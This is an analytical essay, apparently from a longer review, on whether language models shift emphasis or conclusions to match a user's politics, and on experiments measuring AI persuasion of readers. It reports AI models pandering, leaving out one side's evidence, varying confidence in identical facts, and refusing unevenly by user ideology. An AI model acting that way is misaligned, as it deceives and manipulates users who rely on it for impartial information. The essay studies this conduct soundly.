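The premise treatment is closer to an emphasis frame. One question about immigration might mention pressure on public services, and its counterpart might mention economic growth. The average difference was larger for this treatment, at 1.14 points, but it is harder to interpret. In the multiple-choice version, models rated their agreement with independently written statements, and the researchers reversed the scores for statements on the "anti" side. Suppose a model agrees, at 4 out of 5, both that immigration contributes to growth and that it puts pressure on services. After reversal, the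 first answer scores 4 and the second scores 2. The two-point difference looks like a change of position, but the model has only accepted two compatible considerations, and its view on immigration policy may not have changed.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues describe the multiple-choice result as a difference in politically oriented agreement rather than an isolated change in policy stance, and warn that the free-text answers may also reflect engagement with the premise the models were given. The 1.14 points are therefore good evidence that models go along with premises, but weaker evidence that premises change their conclusions.

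### Telling the model about the user

Unlike those two treatments, the third gave the model direct information about the user. The researchers added a short biography before the unchanged survey questions, using 2,700 profiles that combined political ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology had a large effect on all eight models in this part of the analysis. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.83 points for Command A to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B among the open-weight models. It was smaller for the closed models, at 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna.

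The other characteristics made little difference. Among the open-weight models, ideology explained between 12% and 37% of the variation in answers that the rest of the profile left unexplained, and no other attribute explained more than 2%. This result may not apply to the van driver, who told the assistant about her job and not her politics. Unlike her age or education, her job gives her a direct stake in the charge, and the profiles did not include any such stake.

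Some models also varied in whether they answered. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the biography prompts, even after repeated attempts, and failed more often when the user was conservative, so the researchers left it out of the ideology comparison. An average of the completed answers cannot show when a model treats users differently by answering one and refusing another.

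The biography treatment used only multiple-choice questions. A model that picks "agree" for one user and "disagree" for another has changed its stated conclusion, but it has given no reasons, so there is no emphasis to compare.

### A user's identity and a user's opinion

A person who reveals her politics often states an opinion as well, and a model could respond to either. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They used 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short news item that contained evidence for both the left-leaning and the right-leaning position and stayed the same across prompts. Some prompts added a description of the user based on one of nine political types identified by the Pew Research Center, some added a first-person statement of opinion, and some added both. The models could write up to 200 words, and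 a panel of three language models placed each answer on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

All 13 models shifted towards the user's presumed politics when they had only a description of the user. The gap between right-leaning and left-leaning identities ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B to 15.8 for Kimi-K2.5. Ranking the models by their response to stated opinions almost reversed the order, with a correlation of −0.76 between the two rankings, though the exact figure is uncertain with only 13 models. Llama-3.3-70B, among the least affected by identity, moved 10.3 points towards the user's stated opinion, while Kimi-K2.5 moved 5.2 points away from it. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi-K2.5's large shift in response to identity.

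Some of the largest identity effects may come from models speaking as the user rather than tailoring their answers to the user. The prompt asked for an opinion on the article, supplied the description as background, and told the model not to mention the user's social category. When Fu and colleagues investigated why some models shifted less for the most conservative type than for a milder one, they noticed that these models became detached and analytical instead of speaking as the persona, which implies that models sometimes did speak as the persona. If so, part of the effect resembles Simmons's simulated liberals and conservatives, and a model that wrote as the user might answer differently when writing to the user.

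The study also includes a measure close to emphasis. The judges recorded whether each answer treated one position as the only defensible one, and whether it presented one side's facts or arguments but left out the other's.

| Added to the news item | Treats one position as the only defensible one | Leaves out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| User's identity | 30% | 20% |
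| User's opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

Every news item contained evidence for both sides, so any omission came from the model and not the source. Models left out one side's evidence more than twice as often when they were told who the user was. Even then, about 80% of answers included material from both sides, yet the average stance clearly shifted. Models must often have changed their position without leaving out either side, perhaps by changing the order of the points, the strength of the hedging or just the last sentence.

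Omissions and stance also responded differently when a user supplied both their identity and their opinion. The combined shift in stance was well short of the sum of the separate shifts, and close to the larger of the two. The omission rate, however, rose by 11 percentage points with identity alone, 19 with opinion alone, and 30 with both. So a second piece of information about the user may hardly change an answer's stance score while making the answer more selective. This comparison is suggestive at most, because the rates are pooled over all the models and the opinions in the combined condition were written in the persona's voice, which could have made them more forceful.

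The omission measure has other limits. It is all or nothing, so an answer that gives three sentences to the cost of a policy and half a sentence to its benefits might pass. It does not record which side's material was missing. The judges also scored stance in the same pass, so an answer that struck them as very one-sided may have seemed more selective as a result.

### The same position for different reasons

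Users also differ in the values they appeal to. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) separated those values from the position a user was defending. For each of the 62 propositions in the Political Compass Test, a popular political questionnaire, they generated arguments for and against from five political orientations. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach.

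Simulated users then argued with four models from the Qwen and Llama families over five turns. At each turn, judges recorded the model's stance on the proposition and, separately, whether it accepted the user's argument. A stance score alone would miss cases where a model conceded a point without changing sides.

The models accepted arguments for progressive positions 68.4% of the time on the final turn, compared with 26.7% for conservative positions. They also accepted conservative positions more often when the user argued from left-wing values (37.0% of conversations) than from radical right ones (10.8%). After adjusting for position, expertise, style and how far apart the two sides began, Elbouanani and colleagues estimated that the models accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often than right-wing users' arguments. Models that initially disagreed were also 9.4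 points more likely to switch to a left-wing user's side than to a right-wing user's.

In these conversations the user chooses the emphasis and the model is the audience, so the design resembles a framing experiment with a language model in place of the students. The critics' objection to those experiments also applies here, because arguments about the burden on workers and about state overreach make different claims. Annotators checked a sample of the arguments for comparable quality, but the models could still have responded to better arguments rather than to more congenial values.

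Simple flattery does not seem to explain the results, because if a model just agreed with whoever was speaking, left-wing and right-wing users should have done about equally well. In debates reconstructed from the website Debate.org, with both participants in one conversation, the models also preferred the left-wing participant in 61% of eligible comparisons and the right-wing participant in 33%. Further training can change this preference. Qwen3-8B favoured left-wing users by 13.1 points after training on political articles from Wikipedia, but favoured right-wing users by 1.2 points after training on matched articles from Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia.

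This asymmetry is compatible with the shifts in the POLI-SHIFT biographies, because a model can move towards both liberal and conservative users when it has information about their politics and still accept one group's arguments more readily.

### Borrowed vocabulary in real conversations

All these users were artificial, but Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, looked for adaptation in WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They compiled 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", and scored the user's and the chatbot's vocabulary from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). They excluded conversations where the user had asked for a particular political perspective.

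Across 7,674 conversations, each one-point increase in the user's score went with an increase of 0.32 in ChatGPT's. Users who used only liberal terms and users who used only conservative terms are two points apart on this scale, so ChatGPT's scores with them would differ by about 0.64. The relationship was stronger, at 0.42, across conversations by the same person.

That last figure suggests that ChatGPT was responding more to the wording of each conversation than to a fixed picture of the user. Many people in the collection sounded liberal in one conversation and conservative in another, and the chatbot's vocabulary changed with theirs. An assistant may also repeat a user's term just to show that it means the same tax. Bisbee and colleagues caution that the data are observational and that these users, who had sought out an unrestricted interface, are not typical. The measure also covers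 only vocabulary, and an assistant can say "death tax" throughout an answer while still recommending that the tax be kept.

The main experiment in *AI Pandering*, which has not been peer reviewed, used artificial users who argued from a political viewpoint without ever naming it. The paper reports that ChatGPT and Grok changed more than their vocabulary. They recommended different news sources to users with different politics and expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. Varying confidence in this way is more than a change of emphasis. If both users believe the assistant, they will end up with different beliefs about what is true, regardless of how much weight they give each fact.

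### What a stance score leaves out

Several of these studies show that a model's political stance depends on the user, but not that a change in emphasis caused the change in stance. Suppose an assistant advises the van driver against the congestion charge and the father in favour of it, and begins each answer with the reasons that support its advice. Two different processes could have produced these same answers. The assistant may have given more weight to costs in the first answer and reached its conclusion that way, or it may have been going to agree with each user from the start and produced reasons to match.

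A stance score for free text can also confuse emphasis with conclusion. If an answer endorses no position, a judge who has to place it on a scale can go only by what it stresses. The judge might well score the van driver's answer as leaning against the charge because it starts with the cost. The score would then reflect the conclusion the judge drew from the answer, which states none itself. This may help to explain why the POLI-SHIFT judges agreed less often about the closed models. They put the open-weight models' answers in the same category (for, against or neutral) in 70% to 78% of cases, but the closed models' answers in only 40% to 58%. Answers that avoid taking a side would leave more room for disagreement, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

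An unchanged stance score also does not show that the emphasis stayed the same. *Argument Collapse* (2026) illustrates this by comparing models with human writers, though apparently without varying the user. It coded the main arguments in each answer separately from the side the answer took. When it asked models for several diverse answers to the same debate question, 49.6% of the answers supported the proposition, almost exactly the human figure of 49.7%. Yet a typical model produced only about half of the kinds of main argument that people had made.

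There is some evidence that learning about a user can also narrow the range of considerations a model raises. Elbouanani and colleagues cite work by Mundada and others in which revealing a user's belief reduced the diversity of perspectives in a model's open-ended answers. This measure is closer to the van driver's situation than a stance score is, but the range of perspectives can narrow whether or not the conclusion changes.

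Researchers could separate changes in emphasis from changes in conclusion by extending Simmons's design from simulated speakers to users. They would tell the model about the van driver or the father, specify the conclusion, and record which considerations each answer included, in what order and at what length. Because the stated conclusion would be the same, any consistent difference would be one of emphasis. Only an experiment on readers could show whether that difference influences them.

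They could also test whether emphasis drives the conclusion, and here language models have an advantage over students. In the Klan experiment, nobody could observe what a student would have thought of the rally if she had watched one story but held the importance rating that the other would have given her. With a model, researchers can come much closer to that missing case. They could take the discussion of costs and benefits that the model wrote for the van driver, remove any conclusion, and have the model finish it for the father:

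Y(father, M(driver))

M(driver) is the discussion written for the van driver, and Y is the conclusion the model adds to it. If the father now gets the van driver's conclusion, the discussion was probably responsible. If he still gets his own conclusion, the model responded to the information it had about him, regardless of which considerations came first. The test would be imperfect because a model might treat a borrowed discussion differently from one it had just written, and the discussion may leave out some of what affected the conclusion.

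## Whether readers of AI answers are moved by emphasis or by facts

AI text clearly changes readers' opinions. The best evidence on how it does so concerns the number of factual claims in the text, and it points towards content change. But none of the experiments below could separate a change in beliefs from a change in weights, because researchers can't directly change the weight a reader gives to a consideration the way they can replace a model's draft. The news experiments had the same problem.

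### Chatbots with a political lean

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans use a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal for some participants and conservative for others, and a third group used a neutral version.

In one task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They rated their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after. On topics that conservatives tend to favour, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger conservative shift as Democrats who used the neutral one. On topics that liberals tend to favour, the conservative chatbot multiplied those odds by about four in both parties. The neutral chatbot moved both parties to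 the left on these topics, and the liberal chatbot had no detectable effect beyond that.

Much of this was probably content change, because about 81% of the opening questions simply asked what the topic was. Someone who has just learned what a covenant marriage is has few considerations about it to reweigh.

In the other, more familiar task, participants played a mayor dividing spare funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They showed the chatbot their plan, discussed it and then made a final division. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and raised veterans' services by 5.5 and public safety by 3.0. Republicans who used the liberal one moved 5.0 points to education and 3.4 to welfare, mostly from public safety.

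Fisher and colleagues then used GPT-4 to label the arguments in these conversations. The three chatbots' persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, did not differ significantly (p = 0.07), but their frames did. The conservative chatbot stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed equity and vulnerable residents.

This links an AI system's emphasis to people's decisions, but it doesn't show that the emphasis caused them. The hidden instructions could change the frames, the claims and the advice together, and 48% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion on the budget, which some may have followed. The budgets also don't measure only how much weight participants gave each consideration. A mayor might spend more on safety because she cares more about it than before, or because she now thinks crime is rising.

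### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds had a writing assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Half of these people got suggestions that praised social media, and the rest got suggestions that criticised it.

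In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains all of this. They would expect posts to change gradually if the arguments had convinced people, but the assistant affected the posts from the first sentence. Most participants also didn't notice the assistant's bias. Neither point is strong, because a suggestion about cyberbullying can remind or inform a writer within seconds, and people can learn from a source without noticing its bias. The researchers say they can't establish the mechanism. They asked participants afterwards about some beliefs, such as whether social media leads to addiction, but not how much each belief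 counted in their overall judgement.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people, in which attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The research also compared the suggestions with ready-written arguments, which is directly relevant to the role of information. The suggestions changed opinions more, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

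If the arguments made the same points as the suggestions, the act of writing must have some effect beyond the information itself. It might make people give those points more weight. But someone who has just written that the death penalty deters murder may also come to believe it.

### Moving a summary down the page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, came closer to varying emphasis alone. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Most pages included an AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that stressed either benefits or harms.

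Compared with a page without a summary, the benefit summaries raised attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations and the harm summaries lowered them by 0.27. Summaries had more effect at the top of the page than in the middle, by 0.17 for harms and 0.10 for benefits, although the difference for benefits was not significant on its own. If the groups were equal in size, the attitudes of people who read the two kinds of summary differed by about 0.66 standard deviations when the summary was at the top and 0.39 when it was in the middle, a drop of about two-fifths. Position had no detectable effect on people's intentions or on the policies they supported.

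Extra claims on the page can't explain this difference. But readers' beliefs may still have changed by different amounts, because people are more likely to read what comes first. Someone who stops halfway down never reads the summary. The benefit summaries also changed attitudes more among people who were less familiar with the topic, as one would expect if they were learning something, but the harm summaries did not.

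### The number of factual claims

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), language models deliberately argued for a position. The study recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

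The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties a position to values the person already holds, moved opinion less than the basic instruction did.

The researchers also counted the factual claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among models that their developers had already trained for public use.

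This points towards content change. If persuasion depended mainly on reweighing what people already knew, extra claims should have added little, and moral reframing should have been one of the best strategies. Anderson's averaging model shows how new considerations could keep moving an opinion. Suppose a reader starts neutral, her existing view has as much weight as ten claims, and each new claim is worth +3. Her opinion moves to +1.5 after ten claims, +2.0 after 20 and +2.4 after 40, so each claim still moves her, but by less than the one before.

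Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters. When they limited some models to a human debater's message length and speed, the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Persuasion fell by 4.2 points, which erased the AI's advantage over debaters who had practised against it. That is about 0.17 points per lost claim, a little over half the earlier figure. Later claims may count for less, as in the averaging example, but the two studies also used different models and issues.

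People who talked to the limited models gave ratings almost 12 points lower for how much they had learned and for how strong the arguments were, and about 7 points lower for how well understood they felt. This is consistent with content change, but people's sense of having learned something is a weak measure of what they believe.

Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may persuade people a little more, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person responds to. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

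Counting claims also fails to separate information from emphasis. If an assistant makes ten claims about exhaust fumes and one about the daily charge, the van driver can learn more about fumes, but the answer also gives fumes far more space. She might give air quality more weight because of that space alone, even if she already knew every fact.

### Personalisation, accuracy and time

Personalisation had little effect in the 2025 study. Some models received a person's initial opinion and reasons, and others were trained with methods that also used details such as age and political party. Across these methods, personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. This counts against the idea that AI persuades mainly by finding the consideration a person already cares about most. But the models without personalisation could also respond to what people said mattered to them, in conversations that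 averaged about seven turns. The small gain may therefore show only that a profile adds little to a conversation.

Models that supplied more claims were often less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, an automated fact-checker rated 62% of claims as accurate when researchers told the model to use information and 78% otherwise. If people believed the inaccurate claims, they came away with false beliefs. Changing what people believe can therefore do a kind of harm that changing the weight they give to true facts does not. However, when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

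The AI effects also lasted longer than those of the news frames, which were undetectable after ten days. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In the 2026 study, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. People may retain facts longer than a change in emphasis. But the AI effects were also large initially and came from long conversations, so they would have stayed detectable longer even if they faded at the same rate.

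### Taking the facts away

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the role of facts more directly by removing them from some conversations between an AI and people who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first of two experiments, which had 1,290 participants, one version of the AI had to persuade people without evidence, counterargument or reasoning, although it could still say that the theory was false. Another had to inform them without trying to persuade. Other versions wrote shorter replies, presented the exchange as a debate or disclosed that the AI would try to change people's minds.

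The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers removed the evidence and arguments. This is the strongest evidence that the content of an AI's replies changes minds. Because they removed both together, the result doesn't separate the effect of facts from that of reasoning. The study also measured a belief, how likely people thought the theory was to be true, whereas the van driver's opinion of the congestion charge also depends on how much weight she gives each consideration.

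Information may matter less for what people do than for what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that telling models to use information increased their effect on attitudes but not on behaviour. Across eight strategies, the effects on attitudes and behaviour were not clearly correlated (r = 0.18). To change behaviour, facts may need to concern the action itself. In a fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to explain what individual donations achieve, and it increased giving to Save the Children by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. The model and the canvassers differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the facts were responsible.

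### The missing experiment

These studies could not have detected a change in importance, because none reports how much weight people gave each consideration before and after.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Measures of belief | Measures of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Chatbot's political lean | Self-rated knowledge only | None reported |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Writing assistant's lean | After writing | None reported |
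| Xu and colleagues | Summary's stance and position | None reported | None reported |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Model, training and strategy | None reported | Importance of the issue, before only |
| Costello and colleagues | Evidence, aim and format | Before and after | Importance of the theory, before only |

Even the importance measures in the table cover a whole issue or theory rather than a single consideration. The van driver could consider congestion charging a very important issue and still give the daily cost little weight in her opinion of it.

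In the 2025 persuasion study, participants explained their opinion in their own words before the conversation and explained any change afterwards. Coders could check whether the later explanations relied on reasons missing from the earlier ones, which would suggest that new information had changed participants' opinions. This evidence would be limited, since people rarely write down everything they know.

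A better experiment would extend the factorial design for the rally reports to an answer about the congestion charge, varying space as well as order. Four versions would contain the same facts but differ in whether cost or air quality came first and which of the two got more space. The extra words would have to add no information, and the researchers could check this by listing the factual claims in each version and comparing the lists. Further versions would add new facts about cost, so the experiment would measure the effects of both information and emphasis.

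Participants would have to read the whole answer. Otherwise, its order would affect which facts they learned, as position may have done in the search experiment. They would also have to read it without asking questions, because the replies could introduce new facts. Not allowing questions would probably weaken the effect, since GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed message, although some of that difference may have come from additional claims. A second stage could let participants question an assistant that had access only to the original facts. To test whether an AI source matters, the researchers could tell half the participants that an AI system wrote the answer and the other half that a local newspaper did.

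Before and after reading, as in the rally design, participants would estimate the charge's cost to a typical driver and its effect on fumes, and rate the importance of each consideration. Those ratings may not be enough, because people don't always know what has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people saw AI summaries and user reviews of products, and they often underestimated how much the summaries affected their judgements.

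The researchers could therefore also estimate weights from people's choices, by asking them to rate imaginary schemes with known costs and benefits:

S = a − b × cost + d × air

S is support for a scheme on a scale from 0 to 100, cost is what a typical driver would pay each month in pounds, and air is the percentage reduction in fumes. The researchers supply both figures, so participants don't have to estimate them. Then b is how much support falls for each extra pound, and d is how much it rises for each extra percentage point of reduction in fumes.

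Suppose b is 0.4 among people who read the answer that began with air quality, and they expect the real charge to cost a typical driver £50 a month. Cost then reduces their support by 20 points. Among people who read about cost first, cost would reduce support by 25 points if b were 0.5 and they also expected £50, or if b were still 0.4 but they expected £62.50. Asking only about support would show the same five-point difference in both cases. Responses to the imaginary schemes would show the change in b, which suggests importance change, and the cost estimates would show the change in belief.

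Even b would measure more than weight, because it also reflects how bad people think each extra pound is. Someone who had come to believe that poor drivers would pay most of the cost might react to it more strongly. The researchers would have to measure that belief too, or state in each imaginary scheme who would pay.

The search experiment gives a rough idea of how many people this would take. Researchers would need about 700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between them. They would need more people to detect a difference between the effects of emphasis and information, but far fewer than the 76,977 who took part in the 2025 persuasion study. They could also repeat the questions a month later to find out whether changes in weight fade faster than changes in belief.

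## When a different emphasis amounts to a different conclusion

Suppose researchers ran the experiment on the congestion charge and found that emphasis alone changes how much weight readers give to cost. That result wouldn't settle whether an assistant that opens with cost for the van driver and with air quality for the father has told them different things. The two answers contain the same facts and neither states a conclusion, so the question is whether they support different conclusions.

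### Two answers and four readers

The weighted-sum formula makes the dispute easier to see. Suppose the father and the van driver agree about how strong the two main reasons are. Cleaner air is worth +3 to both, and the cost to drivers is worth −3. They differ only in weights. If w is the weight a person gives to air quality, her attitude to the charge is:

A = 3w − 3(1 − w) = 6w − 3

The father gives air quality a weight of 0.55, so he is slightly in favour, at +0.3, while the van driver gives it 0.45, so she is slightly against, at −0.3. Suppose also that an answer shifts 0.10 of a reader's weight towards whichever consideration it opens with. Each answer then moves its reader by 0.6 points, though real effects would vary and fade.

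| Reader | Before reading | After the answer that opens with air quality | After the answer that opens with cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | +0.3 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Van driver | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Undecided resident | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

If the assistant matches each answer to the reader's existing priorities, the father ends at +0.9 and the van driver at −0.9. Neither changes sides, but the gap between them triples, from 0.6 to 1.8. If it swaps the answers, the father ends at −0.3 and the van driver at +0.3, so each ends with the opinion the other started with.

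The last row covers two more residents, who both give the considerations equal weight and have no opinion on the charge. The assistant knows only that one votes for a liberal party and the other for a conservative one, so it guesses that the liberal cares more about air and the conservative more about cost. They finish on opposite sides, at +0.6 and −0.6, though they started in agreement. An assistant might well rely on such a label, since stated ideology changed the models' answers far more than any other attribute in the POLI-SHIFT tests.

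In every row the two answers leave the reader 1.2 points apart, but whether they lead her to opposite conclusions depends on where she began. Someone who gives air quality a weight of 0.70 starts at +1.2 and supports the charge after either answer, at +1.8 or +0.6. With these values, the choice of answer changes which side a reader takes only if her weight on air quality is between 0.40 and 0.60.

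### The case that the conclusion has changed

An opinion depends on weights as well as beliefs, so an answer that changes either can change the opinion. Suppose the assistant had kept the order the same but exaggerated the cost to the van driver. If the exaggeration changed the value she gives to cost from −3 to about −4.1, she would end at −0.9, the same opinion the emphasis produced, and she would vote the same way. Most people would say that the exaggeration gave her a different message from the father's. Someone who cares about the effect on her decision has little reason to object to the exaggeration and excuse the emphasis.

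This argument is most convincing for the undecided residents, who disagree only because they read different answers. It also applies to the swapped answers. With the matched answers, each reader would have ended on the other side after reading the other's answer, though these answers look harmless by comparison because both readers kept their original side.

The strength of an opinion can matter even when the person stays on the same side. Suppose the city offers van drivers a discount that would raise the driver's attitude toward the charge by 0.5 points. If her attitude was −0.3, she would now accept the charge, but if it was −0.9, she would still oppose it. Similarly, when the assistant moves two people further apart, they have less room to compromise.

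Emphasis can also change a person's reasons without changing her position. Druckman describes survey experiments by Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders in which white Americans opposed affirmative action under either of two frames. When the question presented it as an undeserved advantage, their opposition depended largely on racial considerations such as prejudice. When the question presented it as reverse discrimination, their opposition depended more on how far they thought the policy threatened their own group's interests. People who oppose a policy for different reasons will respond differently when the policy changes. A resident who opposes the congestion charge because of the daily cost should drop her objection if the city exempts her, but one who thinks the charge will push traffic into the suburbs should not.

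The problem with this view is that every answer has some emphasis. Suppose the assistant gives all four people the answer that opens with air quality. The father ends at +0.9, the van driver at +0.3, and the undecided residents at +0.6. All four now support the charge, whereas tailored answers would have left them split two against two. Giving everyone the same text could therefore change a referendum's result more than tailoring the text to each person. Anyone who objects to changed weights must say what the weights should be compared with.

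One possible baseline is the opinion a reader would hold after reading both versions. If the versions' effects cancelled out, as those of strong opposing frames largely did in Chong and Druckman's experiments, the father would stay at +0.3, the van driver at −0.3 and the other two at zero. By that baseline, the uniform answer has moved everyone towards the charge. The baseline is imperfect, because the effects may not be equal and the version people read last may count for more. But researchers can measure it, which they can't do with a perfectly neutral answer.

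### The case that it has not

People who think nothing important has changed can point out that the facts are the same, that neither answer makes a recommendation, and that good advisers often vary their emphasis. A surgeon may start with the risk of numb fingers when talking to a pianist and with the weeks of rest when talking to a runner, but still have one opinion about the operation. Listing the risks in the same order for everyone would serve both patients worse.

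Another argument, based on autonomy, is that each resident should decide how much cleaner air counts against money. If an assistant insists on a standard order instead of taking the van driver's priorities as given and starting with them, it puts its own priorities, or its developer's, ahead of hers.

That defence works best for the matched answers, but it doesn't fully cover the van driver's case. She came with a weight of 0.55 on cost and left with 0.65. To serve her values, the assistant only needed to help her apply the weights she already had, without increasing the one on cost. The pianist's case is different because he learns something he needs to know about his hands and probably cares about them no more than before.

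Swapping the answers leaves the facts unchanged and still gives no recommendation, but the answers no longer suit the readers' values. If identical facts and no stated conclusion are enough to defend the assistant, then it can acceptably give the swapped answers, which leave the father against the charge and the van driver in favour of it. Identical facts are not a sufficient defence if the answers must also suit the reader. Appealing to the reader's values also doesn't justify the answers given to the undecided residents, because they had no leaning for the assistant to serve and it acted on a stereotype about how they vote.

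### Whose weights they are

A third view is that a different emphasis amounts to a different conclusion when it determines how much weight the reader gives each consideration, because the assistant has then in effect supplied her conclusion without stating it. If she decides the weights herself, the assistant has helped her reach her own conclusion.

This view distinguishes cases that the other two treat alike. With matched answers, the van driver would be opposed even without the emphasis, but the emphasis accounts for two-thirds of the strength of her opposition (0.6 of the 0.9). With swapped answers, the emphasis determined which side both readers took. The undecided residents disagree only because of the assistant's guess.

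It is harder to say when a weight is someone's own. People often ask for advice because they are unsure what should count. The father may never have thought about what the charge would do to a courier's monthly income. If he reads about it and decides to give it more weight, the change is his, even though an answer prompted it. If only the weights people started with counted as their own, nobody could learn from anyone else what matters.

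A more useful test is whether the reader would keep her new weights after seeing the other version and learning why hers began as it did. The van driver might not mind learning that her answer opened with cost because she drives for a living, since she wanted to know about cost. The undecided conservative might mind learning that his opened with cost because of how he votes. If he then went back to equal weights, the 0.6 points were never really his opinion. This test is hardly needed when a user asks for the best case against the charge, because she chose the emphasis herself.

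This seems the best of the three views for questions of value. It allows an assistant to speak to a person's concerns and explains what is wrong with amplifying or guessing at them. But nobody can apply it by reading the answer alone, because it requires knowing how much weight the reader first gave each consideration and whether she would stand by the new weights.

### Questions of value and questions of fact

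People can reasonably give different weights to cost and air quality when deciding whether cleaner air is worth £200 a month to a van driver, because that is a question of value. But how much the charge would reduce fumes is a question of fact with the same answer for everyone, so driving a van is not a good reason to weigh the evidence differently.

Suppose there are two studies of similar charges. One measured 40 streets and found that fumes fell by 12%, while the other measured 10 streets and found a fall of 2%. If the studies were equally careful, a sensible estimate weights them by the number of streets:

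(40 × 12 + 10 × 2) / 50 = 10%

The assistant describes both studies accurately to both users but stresses the smaller one to the van driver, so she treats the two as equally good evidence and arrives at 7%. The assistant mentions the smaller study to the father only in passing, so he ignores it and arrives at 12%. Every sentence the assistant wrote is true, but both readers now have a worse estimate than the studies support. The van driver's job gives her a reason to care about cost but no reason to trust the smaller study, so the appeal to a user's own values can't justify this kind of tailoring.

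Some facts do differ between users. If the charge is £10 a day, a driver who enters the centre 20 days a month would pay £200, and a father who drives in twice would pay £20. An assistant should give each of them the figure that applies. They may then reach different conclusions about whether the charge is good for them, and both may be right. Whether it is good for the city is a separate question, and the assistant should not present one person's cost as the average.

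Many ordinary questions combine the two. The answer to "Is the pollution bad enough to justify a charge?" depends on how much pollution there is and how much of it people should tolerate. An assistant can give everyone the same estimate of the fall in fumes, with the same account of its uncertainty, and then say that the decision depends on how the user weighs cleaner air against the expense. Any tailoring belongs in the second part. The two parts can't always be separated cleanly, since even choosing which pollutant to report involves a judgement about what matters. Still, users can legitimately reach different conclusions about whether cleaner air is worth the expense, while different estimates of the fall in fumes are a sign of error.

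### How far readers can look after themselves

How an assistant chooses its emphasis matters less if readers can recognise that emphasis and decide for themselves whether to follow it. Druckman argues that citizens mostly can. He holds that emphasis frames do not violate preference invariance, so the remaining worry is that elites might use them to manipulate people.

Druckman collects several definitions of manipulation from other scholars: giving people incorrect or biased information, leading them away from what they would prefer with the best available information, and getting them to act against their interests. He notes that all of these are difficult to apply, because someone has to know what the person would have preferred in other circumstances. For example, if the van driver reads the swapped answer and comes to support a charge that costs her £200 a month, she may have acted against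 her interests, or she may have discovered that she cares about children's lungs.

Druckman avoids the difficulty by asking whether people adopt a speaker's emphasis automatically or think about it first. If they think about it first, they are probably using the frame competently. He cites the experiments by Nelson and others as evidence that people do think about it first. Those experiments found that frames changed the importance people gave to considerations, not the accessibility of those considerations. This fits his view, but people can also reweigh considerations with little thought.

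Better evidence comes from cases where people resist a frame. Druckman describes an experiment by Kimberly Gross in which people read an article about the 1992 Los Angeles riots that blamed either the individuals involved or social conditions. Readers without racial prejudice rejected the article that blamed individuals and became more liberal after reading it. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found that people who saw two competing frames of an extremist rally relied on their underlying principles, so those who generally put freedom above order supported the rally.

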